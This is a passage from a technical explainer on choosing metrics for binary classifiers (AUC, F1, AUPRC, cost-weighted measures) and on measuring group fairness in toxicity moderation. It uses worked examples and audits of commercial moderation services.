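| Partial AUC (average true positive rate at false positive rates up to 10%) | Keeping to a limit that isn't settled yet | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
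| F1 at the deployed cutoff, here 0.5 | Using a product as shipped | 0.328 | 0.650 | 0.476 |
| Best F1 | Balancing precision and recall when the user can set the cutoff | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.481 |
| Lowest cost if a miss costs 2 false alarms | Acting on known costs | 72 | 105 | 160 |
| Lowest cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | Acting on known costs | 300 | 650 | 300 |

(Costs are in false alarms, so lower is better.)

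B beats C in six rows and loses in two, although the scores are the same throughout.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reduce the choice to two questions: whether the user decides about each item separately or has a quota to fill, and whether the user already knows the quota or the costs of errors when comparing models. For a user with a quota, the metric should be precision or recall among the items that fill it if the quota is known, and AUC or AUPRC if it is unknown. For a user who decides about each item separately, the metric should be expected cost or an equivalent if the costs are known. If the costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the expected cost over the plausible range.

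They consider the last situation the most common in practice, but few papers use metrics that suit it. They had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Metrics that average over costs appeared in fewer than 15%.

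Limits on error rates can be hard to justify. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss the requirement that a test find at least 90% of cancers. The cutoff needed to meet it may vary widely with prevalence and with how many false alarms the model raises, so the requirement doesn't follow from any particular view of how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. They reject partial AUC for this reason. The objection is weaker when the limit is set externally, for example by a promise to users that a filter will block at most 4% of harmless comments.

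### Comparing B and C by cost

Suppose a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm. For moderate values of r, B's best cutoff leaves 35 misses and 35 false alarms, for a weighted total of 35r + 35. C's best cutoff leaves 5 misses and 200 false alarms, for a weighted total of 5r + 200. The totals are equal when 30r = 165, so B is better when r is below 5.5 and C is better when r is above it.

| A miss costs | Lowest cost of A | Lowest cost of B | Lowest cost of C |
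|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 52 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 105 | 160 |
| 5.5 | 142 | 227.5 | 227.5 |
| 10 | 232 | 385 | 250 |
| 20 | 300 | 650 | 300 |
| 50 | 450 | 900 | 450 |

B and C tie when a miss is less than 0.54 times as bad as a false alarm, because both then do best by flagging nothing. They also tie when a miss is more than 140 times as bad, because both then do best by flagging everything.

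The table uses the cutoff that minimizes each model's expected cost. Net benefit, the usual cost measure in medicine, instead uses the cutoff that would minimize expected cost if the scores were calibrated. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives divided by r, all divided by the number of items. If a miss is as bad as 2 false alarms (r = 2), that cutoff is 1/3. On the raw scores, A then catches 20 toxic comments with 2 false alarms, B catches 75 with 150, and C catches 50 with 60. Their net benefits are 0.019, 0 and 0.020, so C comes first and B last. Because net benefit penalizes poor calibration and expected cost doesn't, net benefit is the better guide if users will treat the scores as probabilities, and expected cost is better if they will tune the cutoff.

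Van Calster and colleagues apply these ideas to ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery by estimating the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The commonly recommended cutoff is 10%, which implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation. In a test on 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, this cutoff led to 20 misses and 164 false alarms, which together are as bad as 20 × 9 + 164 = 344 unnecessary operations. Advanced surgery for everyone would have led to 460 unnecessary operations and no misses.

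F1 can get worse when a model improves. ADNEX's probabilities were too low on average, and Van Calster and colleagues corrected them. With the cutoff still at 10%, the true and false positive rates both rose. F1 fell because it doesn't count a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, as a 10% cutoff implies. AUC stayed at 0.91 because the correction didn't change the order of the scores.

When costs are uncertain, the range of plausible costs can decide the comparison. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer for women who might take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines disagree about whether to start treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which is equivalent to treating a missed cancer as 32 to 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The model they had adapted to a 2% cutoff had the highest average loss over all possible costs (0.0415, against 0.0263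 for each of the other three) but the lowest over the range from 1.66% to 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662).

If the range for r lies entirely below or above 5.5, it determines which of B and C is better. If the range includes 5.5, we need to compare their average losses. Let c be the false alarm's share of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm, so that r = (1−c)/c. If a miss costs 3 to 10 times as much as a false alarm and every c in that range is equally likely, B is slightly better, with an average loss per 1,000 comments of 35 against 38 for C, in units of that combined cost.

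### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC's basic meaning, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, has nothing to do with costs. But researchers also use AUC to summarize how good a model's decisions will be when the costs aren't known yet. Hand worked out what this use assumes:

1. For each possible c, choose the cutoff with the lowest loss. On calibrated scores, this cutoff is c itself.
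2. Average these lowest losses over the possible values of c, giving more weight to the more likely ones.
3. Use the distribution of the model's own calibrated scores as the weights. If 18% of items have a score of 0.2, for example, then c = 0.2 has a weight of 18%.

The average loss per item then equals 2π(1−π)(1−AUC), where π is prevalence. (If the ROC curve has dents, Hand first bridges them with straight lines.) A higher AUC therefore means a lower average loss, but the weights come from the model under test. For B and C, they are:

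| A miss costs, for B | Weight | A miss costs, for C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 false alarms | 10.0% | 1.2 false alarms | 11.0% |
| 11.5 | 12.5% | 3.1 | 18.5% |
| 30 | 77.5% | 140 | 70.5% |

With these weights, the average loss is 0.030 for B and 0.020 for C, in the same ratio as their distances from a perfect AUC. But most of B's average comes from counting a miss as 30 false alarms, and most of C's comes from counting it as 140. The harm of leaving a toxic comment online can't depend on which program missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

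Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. By default the weights are proportional to c(1−c), which peaks where the two errors cost the same. H is scaled so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A scores 0.53, B 0.36 and C 0.19, so H reverses AUC's order for B and C. This result depends largely on the default weights, because only about 6% of the weight falls where a miss costs more than 5.5 false alarms. Hand calls the default arbitrary and advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use other weights and report the default H as well.

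### The reply from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepts Hand's mathematics but rejects his initial assumption that users choose the cutoff with the lowest expected loss. Users often don't find that cutoff. They may not know how, or the best cutoff on their validation data may not be the best on new data.

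Flach and colleagues consider a user who picks a random item and uses its score as the cutoff, whatever the costs. If every c is equally likely, the average loss is

2π(1−π)(1−AUC) + (π² + (1−π)²)/2

with costs scaled so that a miss and a false alarm add up to 2. Both the way of choosing a cutoff and the weights on costs are now the same for every model, and loss still falls in a straight line as AUC rises. On this reading, AUC is a coherent measure of expected loss.

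A user who takes a randomly chosen comment's score as the cutoff makes poor decisions, though, because that flags about half of all comments on average, when only 10% are toxic. The average loss would be 0.421 for A, 0.440 for B and 0.430 for C, compared with 0.100 for flagging nothing. The reply shows that AUC can be a consistent average, but a moderation team wouldn't choose cutoffs this way.

The same researchers extended the idea to other ways of setting a cutoff. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that each one has a metric that determines expected loss, if every c is equally likely:

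| How the user sets the cutoff | Matching metric |
|---|---|
| Keeps one cutoff whatever the costs | Accuracy at that cutoff |
| Picks a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error, the average gap between the score and the true class (0 or 1) |
| Sets the cutoff to c, treating scores as probabilities | Brier score, the average of the squared gap |
| Flags a random share of items, or a share equal to 1−c | AUC |
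| Finds the cheapest cutoff for each c | Refinement loss, the part of the Brier score that remains after ideal recalibration |

They illustrate this with a naive Bayes model and a decision tree. The naive Bayes model had the higher AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but the tree had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33, where lower is better). The expected losses were:

| Way of setting the cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
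|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Flagging a share of 1−c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes has the lowest loss in the table. It ranked items well but gave them badly calibrated scores, so it is better for a user who relies only on the order of the scores, while the tree is better for one who treats them as probabilities.

Flagging a share of 1−c makes more sense than using a random cutoff, because the user flags more comments when misses are worse relative to false alarms. It can still be a strange policy when positives are rare, because a user who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm flags 90% of all comments.

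Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, later narrowed the disagreement. They agree that AUC is coherent when a user has to flag a certain share of items but doesn't know the share yet, as in fraud screening with a limited staff. But AUC then treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. If a team can review at most 10% of comments, 90% of the range AUC averages over is more than the team can review.

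The dispute is therefore mostly about how people set cutoffs. Hand's objection holds for those who set them by cost, and the reply holds for those who ignore cost or set them by the share of items flagged. Neither side disputes that AUC is a valid measure of ranking. The costs AUC implies for B and C are far from what most moderators would accept, so it is a poor tie-breaker between those two.

### The costs implied by F1

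F1 has a similar defect. With calibrated scores, the cutoff with the highest F1 is half of the best F1. It is also the cheapest cutoff for some pair of costs, and by Elkan's formula, those are the costs for which c is F/2, where F is the best F1. A miss then costs

(1 − F/2) / (F/2) = (2−F)/F

times as much as a false alarm. This is 1.65 for A, 2.08 for B and 3.16 for C, so choosing each model's cutoff by F1 means accepting different costs for different models.

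The ratio starts at 1 for a perfect model and rises as the model gets worse. A model that flags everything has an F1 of 2π/(1+π), which gives a ratio of 1/π, or 10 at 10% prevalence and 100 at 1%. The ratio F1 implies therefore depends on how good the model is and how rare positives are, neither of which measures the harm a miss does.

The defect also appears in the way F1 combines precision and recall. Sumpter notes Hand and Christen's result that F1 is an ordinary weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the classifier. The weight on recall is the number of positives divided by the sum of positives and flagged items. This weight is 50% for B, which flags 100 comments at its best cutoff, and 25% for C, which flags 295.

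A higher best F1 does, however, guarantee a lower cost over a range of cost ratios. An operating point has an F1 of at least F exactly when its cost, measured in false alarms, is at most 2P(1−F)/F, where P is the number of positives and a miss costs (2−F)/F false alarms. For any F between two models' best F1 values, only the model with the higher best F1 has an operating point that meets this limit. That model therefore has the lower cost at every ratio between the two given by (2−F)/F at the best F1 values. For B and C, this guarantees that B has the lower cost when a miss costs between 2.08 and 3.16 false alarms, and the direct comparison shows that it does so from 0.54 up to 5.5. When a miss costs much more than that, best F1 picks the wrong model. We can't tell from a higher AUC at which cost ratios a model has the lower cost.

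One way to keep F1's trade-off from changing with prevalence is to fix it in advance. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* proposes the metric t/(αf + 1−α), where t and f are the true and false positive rates and the user chooses α. The metric ranks operating points exactly as F1 would at a prevalence of 1−α. B's best value is higher than C's at α = 0.9 but lower at α = 0.5. Choosing α still means deciding which errors matter, but the user makes that decision openly and it stays the same on every dataset.

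### The dispute over AUPRC on rare classes

B also leads C on AUPRC, so AUC and AUPRC rank the two differently even though neither needs a cutoff. Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the classifier version with the highest validation AUPRC because many of the abnormalities it is meant to detect are rare.

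A common source for this preference is a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats its argument that the abundant negatives can dominate AUC, so a large improvement in finding positives may barely change it. A's results show the underlying problem at a cutoff of 0.05, where its false positive rate of 0.222 looks moderate on an ROC plot, but its precision is only one third because two thirds of the comments it flags are harmless. Sumpter adds that easy negatives inflate AUC. In a simulation, adding thousands of them raised AUC from 0.68 to 0.96, although the hard negatives were still as hard to tell from positives as before.

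McDermott and colleagues argue that rare positives are the wrong reason to choose AUPRC. They write AUC as one minus the average false positive rate at the positive items' scores. For AUPRC, they divide each false positive rate by the share of items flagged at that cutoff, multiply the average by the share of negatives, and subtract the result from one. Since few items are flagged at high cutoffs, false positives there have much more weight in AUPRC.

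Suppose a ranking of 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments places a harmless comment directly above a toxic one. Swapping the two raises AUC by 1/90,000, or about 0.000011, wherever they are in the ranking. The gain in average precision depends on their position. It is 0.005 if they are the top two, but only about 0.000004 if they rank 500th and 501st, with 95 toxic comments above them.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more. For average precision, this is usually but not always true. A list might start with ten harmless comments, followed by ten toxic ones, then a harmless one and a toxic one. Swapping the last two raises average precision more than swapping the 10th and 11th. The broader point still holds, because correcting mistakes near the top usually raises average precision far more.

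This emphasis suits some decisions and not others. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks like choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters. In cancer screening, a missed case far down the list can be the worst error, so AUPRC emphasizes the wrong end of the list even though cancer is rare. When the use isn't known, they prefer AUC because it treats all ranking mistakes equally. Rarity doesn't settle the choice between B and C either. B is better if a miss is as bad as 2 false alarms and C is better if it is as bad as 20, yet 10% of comments are toxic in both cases.

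McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can harm groups in which positives are rarer. Items from such a group tend to have lower scores, so correcting their order adds less to overall AUPRC. They prove that if scores are calibrated for the group, the correction that most increases AUPRC is almost certainly in the other group as the first group's prevalence approaches zero.

They tested this in simulations with two groups, one with 5% prevalence and the other with 1%. AUC started at about 0.85 in each group. At every step, a program tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Selecting by overall AUC raised AUC in both groups, while selecting by overall AUPRC raised AUC in the group with more positives and lowered it in the other.

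The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups' prevalences were similar, the results were mixed. AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew (rank correlation 0.714, p = 0.047), but that correlation comes from only eight comparisons. The harm is plausible and worth checking for, but its usual size is unknown.

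AUPRC is also awkward for comparing one model's performance between groups, because its value depends on each group's prevalence. *SubROC* (2025), which searches for groups on which a classifier performs unusually badly, found this dependence in synthetic data and concluded that searching with AUC finds such groups more consistently.

Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for medicine. They see no grounds for calling AUC misleading when positives are rare, because rarity is a property of the patient population and doesn't determine how harmful errors are. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives, the patients correctly spared treatment. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives aren't well defined.

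Recent papers haven't settled the choice of metric. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUC and AUPRC for tasks where the share of false alarms among flagged items must stay below a limit. AUC doesn't control that share, and AUPRC measures it at given levels of recall, when the task is to find how much recall is possible within the limit. The paper instead uses an area built around that limit. This is a better argument than one based on the rarity of positives, because it starts from the decision the classifier is used to make.

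There is little direct evidence on which metric picks better models. In *SoftMCC*, Canay (2026) used several metrics to choose among the same candidate models in 18 settings with rare positives. A new probability-based metric ranked the candidates more consistently across data splits than AUPRC did, but the difference was no longer significant after Canay averaged the results from related datasets. The models the new metric chose did no better on test data overall.

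### What precision-recall-gain curves repair

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, keep the focus on positives but correct several faults of the precision-recall curve. The curve's baseline changes with prevalence. The area under it is an arithmetic mean of precision, while F1 uses a harmonic mean, so a model can have a larger area and a lower expected F1. A straight line between two points on the plot also doesn't show the result of choosing randomly between the two cutoffs.

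They replace precision and recall with two gains:

precision gain = 1 − [π/(1−π)] × FP/TP

recall gain = 1 − [π/(1−π)] × FN/TP

Flagging everything now gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any prevalence. Operating points with equal F1 lie on a straight line, and the lines for different F1 values are parallel. Choosing randomly between two cutoffs gives a point on the straight line between their two points. The area under the new curve is related to expected F1 after F1 is converted to a harmonic scale. This area is 0.976 for A, 0.918 for B and 0.859 for C, which ranks them in the same order as AUPRC.

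These curves don't determine whether true negatives should count, and the misclassification costs implied by F1 still vary between models. The area under them is also often ill-defined when samples are small and positives are rare, according to *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing models across groups.

### What to report

A report should let readers apply their own costs and prevalence. For B and C, the essential entries would be:

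| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Cutoff | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| How chosen | Highest F1 on these same comments | Highest F1 on these same comments |
| Toxic comments missed | 35% (26% to 45%) | 5% (2% to 11%) |
| False positive rate | 3.9% (2.8% to 5.4%) | 22.2% (19.6% to 25.1%) |
| AUC | 0.831 (0.78 to 0.88) | 0.888 (0.86 to 0.92) |
| Best F1 | 0.650 (0.57 to 0.73) | 0.481 (0.42 to 0.54) |

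(The ranges are approximate 95% intervals and don't allow for the choice of cutoff.)

Unlike F1 alone, the two error rates and prevalence are enough to calculate precision, F1 and the cost of errors at the reported cutoff, for any cost ratio. They also let readers estimate these results at another prevalence, as long as the error rates stay the same.

"Best F1" means that the authors chose the cutoff to maximize F1, and the report should say on which data. It should also describe any other rule used to set the cutoff. *VAE-Inf*, for instance, flags as many items as there are positives in the dataset, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. AUC measures how well each model ranks items overall. If only the top-ranked items will be used, the report should also give AUPRC or precision at the planned quota.

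For models that support medical decisions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable cutoffs, and a plot of the scores in each class. They advise adding confidence intervals where possible, except for measures like net benefit, where their use is debated. They also mention early advice to have at least 100 to 200 items in the smaller class, a minimum that the example above only just reaches. A report that claims one model is better should also give a confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the same resampled items for both models.

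## Measuring fairness in moderation at one cutoff and across all cutoffs

A moderation classifier can do well on a whole test set and still treat comments about some groups worse than comments about others. To check for this, researchers split the test comments by the group they mention and compare the results. They can compare decisions at one cutoff, which F1 measures, or the order of the scores across all cutoffs, which AUC measures. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about whether a classifier is fair.

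Unequal treatment often comes from the training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in its Wikipedia data but only 0.5% of all comments. Models trained on this data learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, and gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Such studies usually group comments by the people they mention, because nobody knows who wrote them.

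### Gaps between groups at one cutoff

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments about every group. Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate for every group. When one group has a higher false positive rate, harmless comments about it are removed more often, and when it has a lower true positive rate, more abuse of it stays online. Demographic parity does not depend on which comments are actually toxic, so even a perfect classifier violates it when comments about one group are toxic more often.

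Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 comments about group X and 1,000 about group Y. Each set has 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments, and the classifier separates them equally well, but it gives higher scores to comments about Y:

| Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Score if about X | Score if about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 210 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

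Three cutoffs that lie close together give very different pictures of its fairness (each cell gives X first, then Y):

| Cutoff | Share flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% / 39.5% | 10% / 33.3% | 80% / 95% | 0.593 / 0.384 |
| 0.58 | 17% / 17% | 10% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 0.593 / 0.593 |
| 0.65 | 7% / 17% | 2.2% / 10% | 50% / 80% | 0.588 / 0.593 |

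At a cutoff of 0.5, a harmless comment about Y is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one about X. At 0.58, every gap is zero. At 0.65, harmless comments about Y are again more likely to be flagged, but the larger gap is now in the true positive rate, because the classifier misses half of the toxic comments about X and only a fifth of those about Y.

F1 barely changes at 0.65 because X has 30 more misses but 70 fewer false alarms than Y, and at this prevalence the two differences nearly cancel out. Equal F1 is therefore poor evidence that a classifier treats two groups alike.

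A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large gap in decisions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer classifiers, proves that the gap in decisions between two groups can be close to 1 while their average scores hardly differ. If every comment about one group scores 0.51 and every comment about the other scores 0.49, a cutoff of 0.5 flags all of the former and none of the latter. A large difference in scores can also produce no gap. If comments about one group score 0.6 and comments about the other score 0.95, the same cutoff flags them all.

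### Gaps across all cutoffs

AUC computed separately for each group is 0.910 for both X and Y. It can't show that comments about Y get higher scores, because comments about Y are compared only with each other.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, solve this by comparing comments across groups. They call all comments that don't belong to the group in question the background, and add two AUCs to the one within the group:

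- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the chance that a toxic comment from the background outscores a harmless comment about the group. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the chance that a toxic comment about the group outscores a harmless comment from the background. A low value warns of misses.

With X as the background, we count the pairs for Y as before. A toxic comment about X with a score of 0.8 outscores 880 of the 900 harmless comments about Y, one with 0.6 outscores 810, one with 0.3 outscores 600, and one with 0.1 outscores none. That makes 50 × 880 + 30 × 810 + 15 × 600 = 77,300 pairs out of 90,000, so the BPSN AUC is 0.859. The same count for toxic comments about Y and harmless comments about X gives 86,550 pairs and a BNSP AUC of 0.962. The low BPSN AUC and high BNSP AUC together show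 that the classifier scores comments about Y too high relative to those about X.

These numbers have a direct link to the gaps at single cutoffs. By McDermott and colleagues' formula, AUC is one minus the average false positive rate at the toxic comments' scores. The AUC within X and the BPSN AUC for Y both use the toxic comments about X, and so the same cutoffs. The only difference is whose false positive rate they average. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives the average gap in false positive rate:

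0.910 − 0.859 = 0.051

Over those cutoffs, Y's false positive rate is on average 5.1 percentage points higher than X's. The gap is 23.3 points at a cutoff of 0.5 and zero at 0.58. BNSP works the same way for the true positive rate. The average gap is also 5.1 points, but the cutoffs are the scores of X's harmless comments. Two thirds of those scores are 0.1, a cutoff at which the classifier would flag every comment in both groups. The averages show the direction of the bias but are a poor guide to its size at the cutoff a site uses.

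Borkan and colleagues add a more sensitive measure, the average equality gap, which compares toxic comments with toxic ones and harmless comments with harmless ones. In our example, a toxic comment about Y outscores a toxic comment about X in 68% of pairs, and a harmless comment about Y outscores a harmless comment about X in 75%. Subtracting one half gives gaps of 0.18 and 0.25, where zero would mean that neither group tends to score higher. (Borkan and colleagues give several definitions and call them equivalent, but the one based on areas has the opposite sign. Their printed results follow the one based on pairs.)

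In one of the paper's simulations, a group's scores are slightly too high, but not high enough to confuse its harmless comments with toxic background comments. BPSN is 0.99 and BNSP is 1.0, while both average equality gaps are 0.42. The classifier would treat both groups perfectly with a well-placed cutoff, but not with a badly placed one.

In another simulation, the group's scores spread more widely around the same averages, but the scores of toxic and harmless comments still don't overlap. None of the measures detects a problem, yet a cutoff just above the highest-scoring harmless comments from the background would flag some harmless comments about the group. A clean result on all of these measures therefore doesn't rule out a gap at a particular cutoff. Borkan and colleagues warn that not all cutoffs will give the same results.

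### The older pinned AUC

Before BPSN and BNSP, Dixon and colleagues had proposed a single number for each group, the pinned AUC. It is the AUC on a dataset made up half of comments about the group and half of comments drawn from the full test set. In their illustration, a model scores comments containing the word "short" too high. AUC is 0.93 within each of the three groups, "short", "tall" and "average", but pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

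Pinned AUC does not detect the bias between X and Y. The special dataset for Y is three quarters comments about Y and one quarter comments about X, so pinned AUC averages four kinds of pairs: those within Y, those within X, and the two kinds of mixed pairs that BPSN and BNSP measure. The mixed pairs have AUCs of 0.859 and 0.962, which average to 0.910, the same as the AUC within each group. Pinned AUC is therefore 0.910 for both X and Y. Borkan and colleagues give this as a reason for using several measures, because one kind of bias can hide another in a single number.

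Pinned AUC also changes with the share of toxic comments. Dixon, Borkan and their co-authors warn in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that it can obscure bias unless researchers carefully control the mix of classes. If half of the comments about Y were toxic and all score distributions stayed the same, its pinned AUC would rise from 0.910 to 0.926. If only 1% were toxic, it would fall to 0.883. BPSN and BNSP would not change, because each takes its toxic comments from one group and its harmless comments from one group. This matters in practice because the share of toxic comments can vary widely between groups. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset of 1.8 million online comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality are.

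### What the measures found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. They compared its first toxicity model with a later one whose training data included extra harmless text mentioning the affected groups. On 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, the results for some identity terms were:

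| Term | AUC within the group | BPSN AUC | Average equality gap, harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.41 → 0.32 |

The first model could tell toxic sentences about homosexual people from harmless ones almost perfectly. But harmless sentences with the word "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more than half the time, so any cutoff low enough to catch most toxic sentences would also have flagged many harmless ones about homosexual people.

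The later model mostly fixed the order of toxic and harmless sentences, but it still gave higher scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. Its BPSN AUC for "lesbian" was 0.98, yet harmless sentences with that word scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 91% of pairs. A site with a high cutoff might never notice, while one that sends everything above a low cutoff to moderators would probably send them too many harmless comments about lesbians. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on artificial sentences. The later model improved on short comments, but the results changed much less when they included longer ones.

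Which measure matters more depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe three uses of a model that scores comments with the word "gay" too high. If a site removes everything above a cutoff, it suppresses discussion of gay people. If it reviews all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with the word appear sooner and others appear later. If it publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may have no effect on authors. Gaps at the cutoff measure bias in the first use. BPSN, BNSP and the average equality gap are better suited to a sorted queue, or to a company that sells scores to sites with many cutoffs.

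### Two audits of commercial services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four moderation services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. Using comments labelled with the group each one mentions, they compared the share flagged for a majority group (male, white, heterosexual or physically disabled) with the share flagged for all other groups in the same category combined. They counted a comment as flagged if any of a service's scores was at least 0.5, except for OpenAI, where they used the service's own yes-or-no decision.

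OpenAI's service was the least fair by demographic parity. The share of comments it flagged differed by 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Google's service had very small gaps, close to those of a program that decides by coin toss. Achara and Chhabra also compared only comments that another model had rated as negative about the group, and found a similar result.

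Then they raised the cutoff to 0.7, the minimum that Perspective's documentation recommends. Perspective became fairer by demographic parity and Google's service became less fair. The changes appear only in a plot, so their exact size is hard to judge, but their directions show that 0.5 wasn't a neutral choice.

The services' different flagging rates probably explain part of this. At a cutoff of 0.5, Google's service flagged a far higher share of comments than the others. If a service flags 95% of comments about one group, the share it flags for another group can be at most 5 points higher, even if the classifier is strongly biased. Raising the cutoff lowers these shares and leaves more room for a gap. Perspective flagged a minority of comments at 0.5, and the gap also tends to shrink as a service approaches flagging nothing. In our example, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.85 reduces the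 gap in the share flagged from 22.5 points to 7, but the classifier then catches half of the toxic comments about Y and none of those about X.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026 and then close, with no direct help in moving to another service. Sites that switch will need to choose a new cutoff.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services with more than five million queries, using both kinds of measure. Their four datasets have equal numbers of hateful and harmless items, overall and within each group. AUC and F1 disagree about Amazon Comprehend and Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences whose hatefulness is implicit:

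| Dataset | Service | AUC | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Hateful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Amazon | 0.792 | 0.689 | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 0.829 | 0.555 | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Civil Comments | Amazon | 0.974 | 0.922 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 0.972 | 0.877 | 3.3% | 20.9% |

(Hartmann and colleagues label the F1 column simply "F1", but the values match the average F1 of the two classes. The F1 for hateful items alone on ToxiGen works out to about 0.62 for Amazon and 0.39 for Perspective.)

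On Civil Comments, a set of real comments, the two services have almost the same AUC, but Perspective misses more than twice as many hateful comments as the other service and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that cutoffs contribute to the errors, because AUC tends to be higher than accuracy. But AUC is normally higher than accuracy on balanced data even at the best cutoff, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the cutoffs are poorly chosen.

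Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen supports the suspicion, though. On balanced data, accuracy is (1 + t − f)/2, where t and f are the true and false positive rates. If J is the largest value of t − f at any cutoff, AUC is at most 1 − (1−J)²/2. An AUC of 0.829 therefore requires a J of at least 0.415, so some cutoff would have given an accuracy of at least 70.8%, compared with Perspective's actual 61.6%. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on setting cutoffs.

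To compare groups, they used pinned AUC, which they call the most reliable measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff, despite its known limits. Their balanced groups avoid the problem with the mix of classes, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel out. Pinned AUC did pick up the worst case, in which Google's service scored 0.49, no better than chance, on ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. The false positive rate shows the consequence more plainly. Of 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences, the service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

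The two audits thus reach opposite conclusions about Google's service. Achara and Chhabra found it the fairest of four, while Hartmann and colleagues found that it severely over-moderated some groups. Their datasets and ways of combining scores differ, but the choice of measure matters too. A service that flags nearly everything looks fair by demographic parity, but its high false positive rate reveals the over-moderation. An audit that reports a gap should therefore also report the two rates used to calculate it.

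Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the identity word in a sentence and recorded how the score moved. Sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences with a majority-group word. This test keeps differences in what people write about each group from affecting the comparison. Whether an increase of 0.24 changes a decision depends on the sentence's original score and the cutoff.

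### Better ranking, worse decisions

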